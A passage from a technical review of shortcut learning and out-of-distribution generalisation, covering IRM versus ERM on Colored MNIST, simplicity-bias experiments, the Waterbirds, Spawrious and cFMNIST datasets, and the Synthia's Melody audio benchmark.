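- **Test-domain validation**, which they call an oracle, keeps the network with the best accuracy on held-back images from the test environment.

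They do not regard the oracle as a valid way to compare methods, and they limited it to one look per setting, at the end of training. On Colored MNIST with the reversed environment held out, the two methods scored as follows:

| How the settings were chosen | ERM (%) | IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0 ± 0.0 | 10.1 ± 0.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 10.0 ± 0.2 |
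| Test-domain validation (oracle) | 30.0 ± 0.3 | 65.2 ± 0.8 |

IRM has an advantage only in the last row. Some of the 20 candidate settings made IRM work, since the oracle selected them, but the other two rules did not. Leaving out a training environment did not help because colour correlates with the label in the same direction in both, so a network that learns colour from one does well on the other. With only two training environments, each trial network also trains on just one, so IRM has no second environment to compare it with.

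The oracle's 65.2% is close to the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported, which is consistent with their having chosen λ by test accuracy but does not prove it. ERM's score also tripled under the oracle, from 10.0% to 30.0%, with no change to the training objective. Comparing a method tuned on test data with an ERM baseline tuned without it would therefore exaggerate the method's benefit.

Of the three ways to split this dataset, only the one that holds out the p = 0.9 environment is a hard test. When the p = 0.1 environment is held out instead, the training environments have p = 0.2 and p = 0.9. Colour then predicts opposite labels in the two halves of the training data, so it is almost useless overall, and ERM learns shape and scores 72.7%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report an average of 52.0% for ERM on Colored MNIST, which combines two scores of about 73% with one of 10% and is far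 from all three.

On the easy splits, leave-one-domain-out selection lowered ERM's accuracy to about 46%. A network that learns colour from the environment with p = 0.2 is right only 10% of the time on the environment with p = 0.9, and one that learns colour from the p = 0.9 environment is right 20% of the time on the p = 0.2 environment. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% on both, so the selection probably favoured settings under which the networks barely learned.

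Across all seven datasets, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. With the oracle, IRM averaged 69.2% and ERM 68.9%, but IRM led only because of Colored MNIST, and on the other six datasets it averaged almost two points less than ERM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a way to choose its settings is incomplete. This is fair, because someone who deploys a model has no labelled data from the future. But choosing settings by their accuracy on the training environments assumes that the test data will resemble those environments, and Colored MNIST is designed to break that assumption by reversing the colours. The Colored MNIST result is therefore better evidence against choosing λ this way than against the IRM objective. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also say that training-domain validation is not necessarily the right rule, and that every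 method relies on some assumption about the test data that nobody can check in advance.

They also warn against using outside knowledge to solve the dataset. Anyone who knows how Colored MNIST works can convert the images to greyscale and get 73% accuracy, but this does not show how to handle a cue that nobody has identified.

### Objections from theory

Even with the right λ, IRM might find the wrong solution. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a model in which each input combines features that have a fixed relation to the label and features whose relation to the label changes between environments. They assume unlimited data from each training environment, so that any failure comes from the objective.

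If the mixing is linear, IRM is guaranteed to succeed only when there are more training environments than dimensions of changing features. Each environment rules out one way of using those features. With too few environments, some combination of changing features looks stable across all of them, and a predictor that uses this combination satisfies IRM's constraint with a lower loss than the correct predictor. Colored MNIST is an easy case because it has one changing feature and two training environments. Photographs differ in background, lighting, camera and much else, and few collections come from enough distinct environments to meet the condition.

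If the mixing is non-linear, more environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features for inputs near the training data and switches to the ERM solution everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny, and the number of examples needed to tell it apart from the correct predictor grows exponentially with the number of changing features. The predictor gets almost everything wrong in a test environment that is far from the training data and reverses the correlation.

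This proves that a bad solution exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that the example depends on environments that barely overlap, so the predictor can in effect memorise the training environments. In Colored MNIST, each digit can appear in either colour in every environment and only the proportions change, so the predictor would have no unfamiliar region in which to switch its behaviour.

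Kamath and colleagues raise their own objection, which does apply to data like Colored MNIST. They reduce the dataset to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and use labels of +1 and −1 with a squared-error loss. Let *a* be the predictor's output when shape and colour both point to +1, and *b* its output when shape points to +1 but colour points to −1. In the mirror-image cases, the outputs are −*a* and −*b*. The penalty in an environment is zero when the average of the squared output equals the average of the output times the label.

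In their example, shape is wrong 10% of the time and colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Setting both penalties to zero gives two equations:

0.74a² + 0.26b² = 0.70a + 0.10b

0.70a² + 0.30b² = 0.65a + 0.15b

One solution is a = b = 0.8, which ignores colour. Another is a ≈ 0.96 and b ≈ 0.29, which depends heavily on colour. The second solution has the lower training loss, so IRM with a single multiplier w selects it. When colour is wrong 90% of the time, the second solution has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the predictor that ignores colour.

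Adding training environments does not remove the bad solution. The coefficients in these equations change linearly with the error rate of colour, so any solution that satisfies two of the equations also satisfies the equation for every other error rate. Kamath and colleagues prove that the failure persists even with infinitely many training environments. The original form of IRM, which allows any function as the classifier w, does not have this problem, but it is too hard to solve.

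In this example, the failure affects only the network's confidence. All the predictors follow shape every time, so they give the same yes-or-no answers and would all score 90% accuracy. Solving the equations for other error rates shows that the second solution exists only if label noise makes shape wrong less than about 15% of the time. Colored MNIST, the dataset that made IRM look good, happens to have enough label noise to avoid this failure. Shape is wrong 25% of the time there, and Kamath and colleagues find that the single-multiplier version chooses the predictor that ignores colour.

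*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) addresses the same two-bit failure by combining IRM with V-REx, a method that penalises differences in average loss between environments. In the example from Kamath and colleagues, the predictor that ignores colour has a loss of 0.18 in both training environments, while the bad solution has losses of about 0.15 and 0.17. Requiring equal losses therefore excludes the bad solution, but it could also exclude good ones. Kamath and colleagues point out that even a correct predictor can have different losses in different environments. For example, if one environment has noisier labels than another, V-REx would penalise a network that relies on shape.

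### The same digits with different causes

Ahuja and colleagues made new versions of Colored MNIST to find out when IRM should beat ERM. In the version they built by selection, where shape always gives the right label, the two methods did about equally well. Their other versions keep the 25% label flips and change what determines the colour.

They call the original dataset *anticausal*. In the *confounded* version, the colour code is usually 1 if the program flipped the label and usually 0 if it did not. The flip affects both the final label and the colour, so it is a confounder in the strict sense.

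Colour alone then gives almost no information about the label, since flips are equally common for both classes, but it does indicate whether to trust the shape. The best rule for the training data is to follow the shape when the code is 0 and give the opposite answer when it is 1. This rule is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test, the same as the colour rule in the original. A check for correlation between colour and label would find almost nothing, even though a network could still depend on colour.

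The *hybrid* version uses a random draw for each image to decide between the two mechanisms.

| Version | What determines the colour | Best rule for the training data | Result in the reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Selection from randomly coloured digits | Shape | IRM and ERM similar |
| Anticausal (original) | The final label | Colour | IRM better |
| Confounded | Whether the label was flipped | Shape, reversed for one colour | IRM better |
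| Hybrid | Either of the last two, at random | Depends on the mix | IRM better |

Ahuja and colleagues trained on between 1,000 and 60,000 images, with ten trials for each size. On the last three versions, ERM did badly at every size. IRM did better than ERM on the confounded version, but its error rate of 0.45, against 0.7 for ERM, was only slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A model that classified perfectly by shape would have an error rate of 0.25. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that correlations created by a confounder may need more data to overcome.

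Their theory matches this pattern. Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM both approach the correct solution and need similar amounts of data. With confounded or anticausal features, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data, while IRM comes close to the correct solution. The proof covers linear and polynomial models. The number of training environments it requires grows with the number of input dimensions, or with a power of that number for polynomials. A coloured digit has 1,568 input values in DomainBed's format, so the guarantee does not explain why two environments were enough in the experiments.

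In a dialogue at the end of their paper, Ahuja and colleagues answer DomainBed by arguing that ERM is at a disadvantage in some settings no matter how one selects the model. The oracle scores of 30.0% and 65.2% support this argument, but the scores of 10.0% and 10.1% show that the advantage over ERM is of little use to someone who cannot find the right λ.

Real tasks may not resemble the original dataset. Ahuja and colleagues note that many datasets are not anticausal, because people assigned the labels by looking at the images. Arjovsky and colleagues expect ERM to have a good chance of succeeding on such data if the annotators apply the same standard everywhere. They expect IRM to be more useful when the label comes from a source other than the image, such as a biopsy.

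Colored MNIST also keeps the mix of digits and the frequency of each label the same in all environments, which could help other methods. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a method that makes the features of each class look alike across environments could in principle solve it as well as IRM does. In DomainBed, however, one such method, a class-conditional version of DANN, scored only 40.5% on the reversed environment with the oracle and 10.4% with training-domain validation.

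### One name, several datasets

Papers often build "Colored MNIST" differently, and their scores are comparable only when they use the same recipe. Arjovsky and colleagues used red and green digits, with two fixed training environments and one fixed test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe red and blue digits, pool all 70,000 images before dividing them, use a convolutional network, and average over three choices of test environment. They give the environments as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 in their list of datasets, but as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in their results tables. Ahuja and colleagues use the name for four datasets with different causal structures, and report error rates instead of accuracies. Ye and colleagues checked their shift measures on still other versions, one of which has blue test digits.

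These choices can change a result substantially. ERM's score on "Colored MNIST" is 17.1% in the 2019 paper and 52.0% in DomainBed's main comparison, yet ERM did worse in DomainBed on the split that both studies used. Before comparing two scores, a reader needs to know how often the labels are wrong, what determines the colour, which environment was held out, and which data the researchers used to choose the settings.

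## Controlled image experiments: which cue a network learns

In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so ordinary training leads a network to use colour. But networks also learn cues that predict the label no better than the intended feature, and sometimes cues that predict it worse. Whether a network learns such a cue depends on how well the cue predicts the label, how easily the network can extract it, and how many training examples are *counterexamples*, in which the cue points to the wrong label.

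### Joining an easy image to a hard one

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) stacked a handwritten digit and a small colour photograph into a single image. One class paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired the digit 1 with a truck. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, then shuffled either the digits or the photographs among the test images to break their relation to the label. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on the predictions, while shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The networks ignored the photographs even though they could be learned, as one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

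Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*. To define simplicity exactly, Shah and colleagues also built numerical datasets and counted the straight pieces each feature's decision boundary needs. A linear feature needs one piece, a threshold with one class above it and the other below. A "7-slab" feature alternates between the classes in seven bands, so it needs six thresholds. Even when 249 features were 5-slabs and only one was linear, all of them perfectly predictive, the networks used only the linear one.

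In those datasets the simple feature was always right, so networks could ignore the others without losing accuracy on familiar data. Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature unreliable. For 10% of examples, they drew its value from a narrow zone around zero where it gives no information about the label, which limits a classifier that uses only this feature to 95% accuracy. The 7-slab features still predicted the label perfectly. The networks reached at least 98.4% accuracy on training data but only 94.0% to 94.9% on test data, so they had probably memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong. Their test accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled. With the simple feature removed, networks of the same sizes reached 100%.

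Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer behaves this way on a simplified version of the data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined the bias rigorously, without depending on datasets with such neatly separated features, and showed that networks of the same kind have it.

### Several cues that predict equally well

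In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared colour, shape, scale and orientation as cues for classifying simple drawn shapes. In their training images, all four varied together, so each of the three classes had its own colour, shape, scale and orientation. A network could use any one of these cues to classify every training image correctly. The researchers then tested the network on combinations that never occurred in training, such as the colour of one class with the shape of another.

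The experiment compared three kinds of network, each trained ten times: a fully connected network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. In all three, the predictions followed colour almost perfectly. For the fully connected network and the transformer, accuracy on the other properties was 33.3%, which is chance level for three classes. ResNet20 made some use of scale, less of shape and least of orientation.

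Scimeca and colleagues measured the complexity of each property by looking for the smallest ResNet20 that could memorise its labels with under 1% error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters (adjustable weights), scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This matches the order in which ResNet20 used them. The match is partly expected, because complexity was measured with the same type of network. It shows that large ResNets use the properties that small ResNets can learn with few parameters, which is weaker evidence than showing that colour is simple in an absolute sense.

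Their explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. To check this, they disturbed the weights of networks that had learned one property, then retrained the networks on the ambiguous images. Networks that had learned colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while networks that had learned other properties drifted towards colour. However, shape withstood larger disturbances than scale, even though the complexity estimate rated scale as simpler.

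When ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well in photographs of faces, networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. None of the three accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those in training, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. With real photographs, this kind of test can rank only annotated properties.

### Predictivity against availability

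Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied both how well a feature predicts the label, which they call *predictivity*, and how easily a network can extract it, which they call *availability*. Each of their examples starts as two numbers, z_s for the cue and z_c for the intended feature. Predictivity is the probability that the sign of the number matches the label. The program then turns the two numbers into an input with 100 values:

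x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and the amplification factors α_s and α_c set availability. A larger factor is comparable to an object filling more of an image.

Some use of the cue is correct here, because it carries a little information that the intended feature lacks. Hermann and colleagues set the correlation between the two at 0.6 within each class. With that correlation, if the intended feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and the cue 0.85, the best possible classifier gives the intended feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the cue. It is right 90.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the intended feature alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore define *shortcut bias* as reliance on the cue beyond that of the best classifier.

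Networks relied more on the amplified feature when the two features were equally predictive, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was less predictive. At a predictivity of 0.85 and 64-fold amplification, the bias toward the amplified feature grew with the number of layers. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce it. An amplified feature needs smaller weights to affect the output, which helps explain why networks learn it quickly. This is equally true of linear networks, however, so it cannot fully explain the bias.

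They repeated the test on images that contained a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape set by one of the two numbers. When the circle was much larger, an 18-layer network (ResNet18) relied too heavily on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour predicted the label better. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks so often use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

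*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) later found that a cue's availability in a trained network rose as its correlation with the label increased. A researcher can set a cue's amplification and predictivity separately when generating data, but making the cue more predictive also makes it easier for the network to use.

### Counterexamples and the learning rate

How much counterexamples influence a network depends on how it is trained as well as on how many there are. Barsbey and colleagues varied the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Counterexamples made up between 2.5% and 10% of the training examples in their generated and altered datasets. In one dataset, Double MNIST, the network had to name the digit on the left, and a brighter digit on the right usually matched it.

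Most networks were trained until they classified every training example correctly, so even those that relied on the cue had fitted the examples where it didn't match the label. Networks trained with higher learning rates still did better on test sets where cue and label were uncorrelated. The main plots rescale each measure to its own range, so they show that the direction of the effect was consistent but not how large the gains were.

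The proposed mechanism starts from the observation that networks learn simple cues early. At that stage, they get most examples right and the counterexamples wrong. A high learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident, including when it is wrong. The usual training loss penalises confident mistakes heavily and confident correct answers hardly at all. If the network's output is the log-odds of its answer, m, then the loss is

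correct answer: log(1 + e^(−m))  wrong answer: log(1 + e^m)

If a network follows the cue on all 1,000 examples from two classes, and 25 of them are counterexamples, those 25 make up 30% of the total loss at m = 2 (88% confidence) and 98% at m = 6 (99.8% confidence). At m = 6, training acts almost as if the other 975 examples were absent, and the cue doesn't help on the 25 counterexamples.

Barsbey and colleagues found that accuracy on data without the correlation was higher when counterexamples reached a larger peak share of the training loss. This supports the mechanism but does not prove it, because the learning rate could affect accuracy and loss share separately. They also found that a higher learning rate improved the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained transformer on the CelebA photographs. Training eventually becomes unstable as the rate increases.

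The 2020 experiments by Shah and colleagues suggest another limit. They searched over learning rates and other settings, but the networks still ignored the perfect 7-slab features. They selected settings by validation accuracy, which would have favoured any network that had learned those features. One possible reason for the difference is that their unreliable examples had cue values close to zero. A network that followed the cue would make only low-confidence errors on those examples, so they would not come to dominate the loss.

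### Birds pasted onto land or water

Most of these experiments use simple inputs. Waterbirds images, made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, are closer to ordinary photographs, but the birds differ in pose and visibility as well as species.

The classes are also uneven. If 95% of the waterbirds are on water, the 56 on land are the other 5%, so about 1,120 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds, which is less than a quarter. A network could therefore do well by defaulting to "landbird" on ambiguous images. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that this majority became a second shortcut. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which balancing the classes was enough to remove most of the difficulty.

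Low accuracy on waterbirds over land can therefore come from the background, the rarity of waterbirds, or both. Comparing it with accuracy on waterbirds over water helps separate these causes. A network that predicts "landbird" too often will make mistakes in both groups, while one that relies on the background will make them mainly on waterbirds over land.

### Dogs from a text-to-image model

Lynch and colleagues built their own benchmark, also called Spawrious, to avoid these problems. It contains 152,064 images, with equal numbers of four dog breeds in six settings, such as jungle, snow and beach. A program filled in a template with a breed, a place, a fur colour, a pose and a time of day, and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced a picture from each description. A second model captioned the pictures, and the program discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as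 "dog".

In the *one-to-one* versions, each breed appears against its own background in 97% of its images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images of every breed share a single neutral background. In the hard version, most training bulldogs are in the jungle and most training dachshunds are in the mountains, but all the test bulldogs are in the mountains. The other training bulldogs are on a beach, so no training image directly contradicts the rule that mountains mean dachshunds.

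In the *many-to-many* versions, two breeds share two backgrounds in training and the other two breeds share two different ones, with no exceptions. The pairs of breeds swap backgrounds in the test. The table shows test accuracy for ordinary training (ERM) and for the best of the six methods that Lynch and colleagues compared.

| Version | ERM, ResNet18 (%) | ERM, ResNet50 (%) | Best method, ResNet50 (%) |
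|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 72.2 | 77.5 | 89.7 |
| One-to-one, medium | 69.9 | 76.6 | 81.1 |
| One-to-one, hard | 65.7 | 71.3 | 80.4 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 72.5 | 83.8 | 85.8 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 51.4 | 53.1 | 67.8 |
| Many-to-many, hard | 47.0 | 58.7 | 68.9 |

All the methods scored 98–99% on new images with the training backgrounds. In the hard many-to-many version, the background only narrows the choice to two breeds, so a network that ignored the dog would have scored about 50%. The networks must therefore have learned something about how the breeds look. In the test, a network that used the background to choose the pair of breeds, and the dog's appearance to choose between them, would score zero. ERM with a ResNet50 scored 58.7%, so the dog's appearance outweighed the background more often than not.

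The errors also suggest that the background influenced the predictions. In the hard one-to-one version, the most common mistake was to classify a dachshund as a labrador. The test dachshunds stood in snow, as did most of the labradors in the training images.

Lynch and colleagues chose the easy, medium and hard versions by how well an ERM classifier did on them, so the comparison may exaggerate ERM's disadvantage. They give no theoretical reason for the differences in difficulty. The difficulty labels also don't fully carry over to the larger network, which did worse on the medium many-to-many version than on the hard one. In the medium one-to-one version, the test corgis are in snow, which appears nowhere in the training data, so that test combines a changed correlation with an unfamiliar background.

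The image generator may also draw corgis in the jungle smaller or less accurately than corgis on a beach, because the description specifies only the breed and the place. A caption that mentions a dog does not confirm the breed. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from how the generator draws the dogs, although the pattern of errors suggests that the background accounts for much of it.

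### Clothing with a patch, a background or a tint

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared different kinds of cue on the same task. To build their dataset, cFMNIST, they randomly resized and rotated small greyscale pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST and pasted them onto photographs. The network has to identify which of ten types of clothing is shown. The cue is a coloured square in the top left corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a colour tint over the whole image.

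The cue agrees with the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. With ten classes, a random cue would agree 10% of the time, so even the weakest setting is five times chance. Each dataset has 20,000 training images, so the cue disagrees with the clothing in 10,000, 4,000 or 1,000 of them. One test set keeps the training correlation, and the other assigns cues at random.

As the agreement rose, ordinary networks did better on the first test set and worse on the second, and the losses were largest for the square and the tint. Dembinsky and colleagues tested the networks on images with only the clothing or only the cue. For ResNet18, the square alone gave higher accuracy than the clothing alone at all three levels of agreement. With backgrounds and tints, the clothing mostly gave higher accuracy at 50%, the two were close at 80%, and the cue increasingly gave higher accuracy at 95%.

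The network relied on the square even when the square was wrong half the time, although the square covers a small part of the image and the background covers most of it. This complicates the idea that larger features are easier to use. A plain square in a fixed position is probably easier to recognise than the subject of a varied photograph, which fits the complexity estimates of Scimeca and colleagues better than it fits an explanation based on size alone.

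A program controls the cue and the position of the clothing, but some properties of the original pictures remain. It cuts out each item by keeping only pixels above a brightness threshold, so the background may show through dark parts of a garment. Small grey clothes pasted over photographs are also very different from the images most people would want to classify.

### Does a plausible explanation mean the network has stopped using the cue?

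Developers often check a network with an explanation method, which maps the pixels that supposedly mattered for a prediction. If the map highlights the clothing and not the coloured square, the network appears to be using the intended feature. Some training methods reward a network directly for producing such maps. Dembinsky and colleagues used cFMNIST to test whether this training changes what the network does.

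They compared two approaches that use a mask marking where the clothing is. The first penalises the network when its explanation highlights pixels outside the mask, or rewards it when the explanation matches the mask. The second changes the training images, and worked best when it added copies with everything except the clothing replaced by a uniform colour.

Training on the explanations raised the share of the highlighting that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing-only images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the explanations less. These gains are a best case, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the test set with random cues.

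They also measured *fidelity*, how well an explanation identifies the pixels that affect the prediction. The test replaces pixels in order of their supposed importance and records when the prediction changes, then repeats this in reverse order. If a network relies on the coloured square, a very faithful explanation will highlight the square.

In one case, the square agreed with the clothing 95% of the time and the network was trained with all the methods combined. It became more accurate when the cues were random, it did worse on images with only the square, and its explanations focused more on the clothing. By all three measures the training had worked, but the fidelity of the explanations fell. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the explanations had shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour had. An explanation that looks right is therefore not enough to show that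 a network has stopped using the cue.

A tint is a harder case because it also covers the clothing. An explanation could highlight only the garment even if the network was using only its colour. Masking the surroundings does not separate the garment from its tint, and the clothing-only training images helped less with tints than with squares. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, found a related difference in medical scans, where localised cues and cues spread across the image affected a network's layers differently.

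## Synthia's Melody: audio generated from a script

A script computes all of the sound in Synthia's Melody, whereas most of the controlled image datasets contain parts that the researchers did not make, such as clothing photographs or pictures of dogs from an image generator. Lin and colleagues designed it as an audio counterpart to Colored MNIST, with key in place of shape and timbre in place of colour. They published the algorithm, so a reader can work out which properties of a melody predict the label.

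### Keys and chords

The pitch of a note depends on the frequency of its sound wave. Doubling the frequency raises the note by an *octave*, and notes an octave apart share a name. Western music divides the octave into twelve equal steps, called *semitones*. A *scale* uses seven of the twelve notes, starting from a home note, and the spacing between them determines whether the key is major or minor. With twelve possible home notes and two spacings, there are 24 keys. Most people hear major keys as happy and minor keys as sad.

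The two scales that start on C differ in only two notes:

| Key | Notes |
|---|---|
| C major | C, D, E, F, G, A, B |
| C minor (harmonic) | C, D, E♭, F, G, A♭, B |

Lin and colleagues use the harmonic minor scale, one of several versions of the minor scale, which gives each of the 24 keys its own set of seven notes. The natural minor scale on A has the same notes as C major, so a list of notes would not be enough to tell which of those two keys a melody was in.

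A *chord* is a group of notes that sound together. A *triad* is a chord of three notes, each two places further up the scale than the last, such as C, E and G in C major. A *seventh chord* adds a fourth note, two places further up again. Musicians number chords with Roman numerals, according to the scale note on which the chord starts. Triads come in four types, depending on the gaps between their notes:

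| Type of triad | Gaps in semitones | In a major key | In a harmonic minor key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 4 and 3 | I, IV, V | V, VI |
| Minor | 3 and 4 | ii, iii, vi | i, iv |
| Diminished | 3 and 3 | vii° | ii°, vii° |
| Augmented | 4 and 4 | None | III+ |

### From key to waveform

Given a label, the script makes a clip as follows:

1. It picks one of the twelve home notes at random and builds the major or minor scale on it.
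2. It picks a number of chords from three to seven, then draws that many triads from the seven in the key, allowing repeats.
3. If the first, fourth or fifth triad of the key is missing, it puts that triad in place of a randomly chosen chord.
4. It tosses a coin. On one outcome, every triad on the second, fifth or seventh note of the scale becomes a seventh chord.
5. It moves each note of each chord to a random octave between 130.81 and 523.25 Hz, a range of two octaves.
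6. It gives each chord a random duration between 0.2 and 0.9 seconds, and repeats the whole sequence until it fills four seconds.
7. It plays the notes with one wave shape and one loudness pattern.

Step 3 guarantees that the notes determine the label. In C major, the first, fourth and fifth triads are C-E-G, F-A-C and G-B-D, which together contain all seven notes of the scale. The corresponding triads in a minor key also cover its whole scale. Even a three-chord clip therefore has enough notes to identify its key, and a perfect rule based on key would score 100%. But in Colored MNIST, the flipped labels limit a perfect rule based on shape to 75%.

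The random choices also remove some of the hints found in composed music. A clip, which is more a sequence of chords than a tune, doesn't have to begin or end on the home chord, and the lowest note of a chord doesn't have to be the one it is built on.

The wave shape in step 7 determines the timbre. A sine wave contains only its own frequency, while other shapes add *harmonics*, which are fainter tones at whole multiples of that frequency. The documentation of PyTheory, a Python package for music, describes the harmonics of each shape. A square wave contains only the odd harmonics, with the nth at 1/n the strength of the main tone. A triangle wave has the same harmonics but at 1/n², so it sounds softer. A sawtooth wave has both odd and even harmonics at 1/n, which makes it bright and buzzy.

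The loudness pattern, or *envelope*, has four settings: how long the sound takes to rise, how long it takes to fall to a steady level, what that level is, and how long it takes to fade. Synthia's Melody can make a melody grow louder, grow quieter or stay stable, but Lin and colleagues kept it stable in all their experiments. The output is a sound file with 16,000 values per second, or 64,000 for a four-second clip.

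For each wave shape, Synthia's Melody uses 40,000 melodies for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. A number called a random seed fixes all the script's random choices, and the seeds are the same for all four shapes. Every melody therefore exists in four versions with the same chords and durations, whereas the celebrity photographs in CelebA have no matched versions to compare.

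To check that people can hear the label, Lin and colleagues played 31 members of the public one major and one minor example, then asked them to classify ten randomly chosen clips. The mean and median scores were both 8 out of 10, compared with an average of 5 for guessing. Scores did not correlate significantly with years of professional musical experience, and two people with none got all ten right. The difference between the labels is therefore audible without musical training, although ten clips are too few to show how much the difficulty varies across the test set.

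### Training on sine waves and testing on square waves

The first experiment tests domain shift. Lin and colleagues used SampleCNN, a convolutional network that takes the raw waveform as input, with nine blocks of layers. It returns a score between 0 (minor) and 1 (major). They started with a training set of sine-wave clips and varied the proportion replaced with square-wave clips, in 12 levels from none to half. At each level they trained five networks and tested them on square waves.

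When the training data had no square waves, the network classified every square-wave clip as minor, which gives 50% accuracy if half the test clips are major. The test melodies are the same for every wave shape, so the failure must come from the waveform rather than from harder melodies.

Harmonics offer a possible explanation, though Lin and colleagues do not discuss it. A square wave includes the fifth harmonic of each note, which lies two octaves and four semitones above it. A C minor chord (C, E♭, G) played with square waves therefore also contains a faint E, the note that would make the chord major. A network trained on sine waves, which have no harmonics, would not have needed to separate them from the main tones. This would explain why it became unreliable, but not why all its errors were major keys classified as minor.

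Adding just two square-wave clips to the training set made the network's scores on the square-wave test set spread over a much wider range. However, its accuracy came close to the in-distribution level only when square waves made up a considerable share of the training set. A wider spread of scores is therefore not a sign that the network has learned to recognise the key.

The loss mechanism that Barsbey and colleagues proposed might explain why two clips have so much influence. If at least one of them is major, a network that confidently labels all square waves as minor will misclassify it, and one confident error can add more to the training loss than thousands of correct answers combined. The network can reduce that loss by becoming less confident about all square waves or by memorising the clip, without learning anything about keys.

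The experiment also shows a weakness in the shift measures of Ye and colleagues. Diversity shift counts only timbres that are absent from either training or testing. It is 1 when the training set has no square waves, and two square-wave clips halve it because square waves then occur in both sets. Replacing half the training clips with square-wave clips lowers it further, but only to about 0.25, and correlation shift stays close to zero throughout. Most of the fall in measured shift therefore comes from the first two clips, although the network needs many more to classify square waves well.

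### Linking timbre to key

In the second experiment, the training set contains both timbres and the link between timbre and key varies. A *biased* clip is a major melody on a sine wave or a minor melody on a square wave. Lin and colleagues set the proportion of biased clips in training at 11 levels from 0.0 to 1.0. They tested each network on the in-distribution, neutral and anti-bias sets, and repeated the training five times.

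They do not say what fills the rest of the training set. If the other clips were all mismatched (major on square, minor on sine), then level 0.5 would be neutral and level 0.0 would be a complete correlation in the reverse direction. The three test accuracies would then differ greatly at level 0.0. In fact they separate only at 0.7, so the remaining clips are probably balanced, with timbre independent of key. Half of those also match by chance, so at level *s* the share of clips in which timbre and key agree is

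r = s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

On this reading, level 0.7 means 85% agreement and level 0.9 means 95%. The 90% example used earlier to explain the test sets corresponds to level 0.8. The formula is inferred from the results, so anyone who reuses the benchmark should check it against the code.

Above level 0.6, the network's scores on the neutral set became less confident, first for major melodies and then for minor ones. From level 0.7, accuracy fell on the neutral and anti-bias sets but stayed high on the in-distribution set. At level 1.0, accuracy was 0% on the anti-bias set and no better than chance on the neutral set, the same as a rule based only on timbre would score.

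At every level below 1.0, the best rule for the training data is to use the key and ignore the timbre, because the key always gives the correct label. A timbre rule at level 0.7 would be wrong on about 15% of the training clips, yet the network began to depend on timbre around that level. Hermann and colleagues produced the same bias towards a less predictive cue with amplified features. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, colour was the better cue for the training data.

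However, the level at which the three accuracies separate is a poor measure of when the network starts to use timbre, because the test sets change along with the training set. With *a* and *b* again as the accuracies on agreeing and conflicting clips, the difference between the in-distribution and anti-bias scores is

[r·a + (1 − r)·b] − [(1 − r)·a + r·b] = (2r − 1)(a − b) = s(a − b)

Suppose a network is 20 points less accurate on conflicting clips. At level 0.9 the two test scores would differ by 18 points, but at level 0.1 they would differ by only 2, which is easy to miss on a graph. The neutral set avoids this problem because its makeup is the same at every level. Reporting *a* and *b* separately would be even clearer.

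Lin and colleagues conclude from the result at level 1.0 that the shortcut acts as a mask that stops the network from learning anything else, even though it has enough capacity. The scores show that the network follows timbre whenever timbre conflicts with the key, but it could still contain information about the key that is too weak to affect the output. One could test this by freezing the network and training a new final layer on balanced clips. It is also unsurprising that the network relies on timbre at level 1.0, since timbre gives the correct answer for every training clip.

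### How domain-adversarial training works

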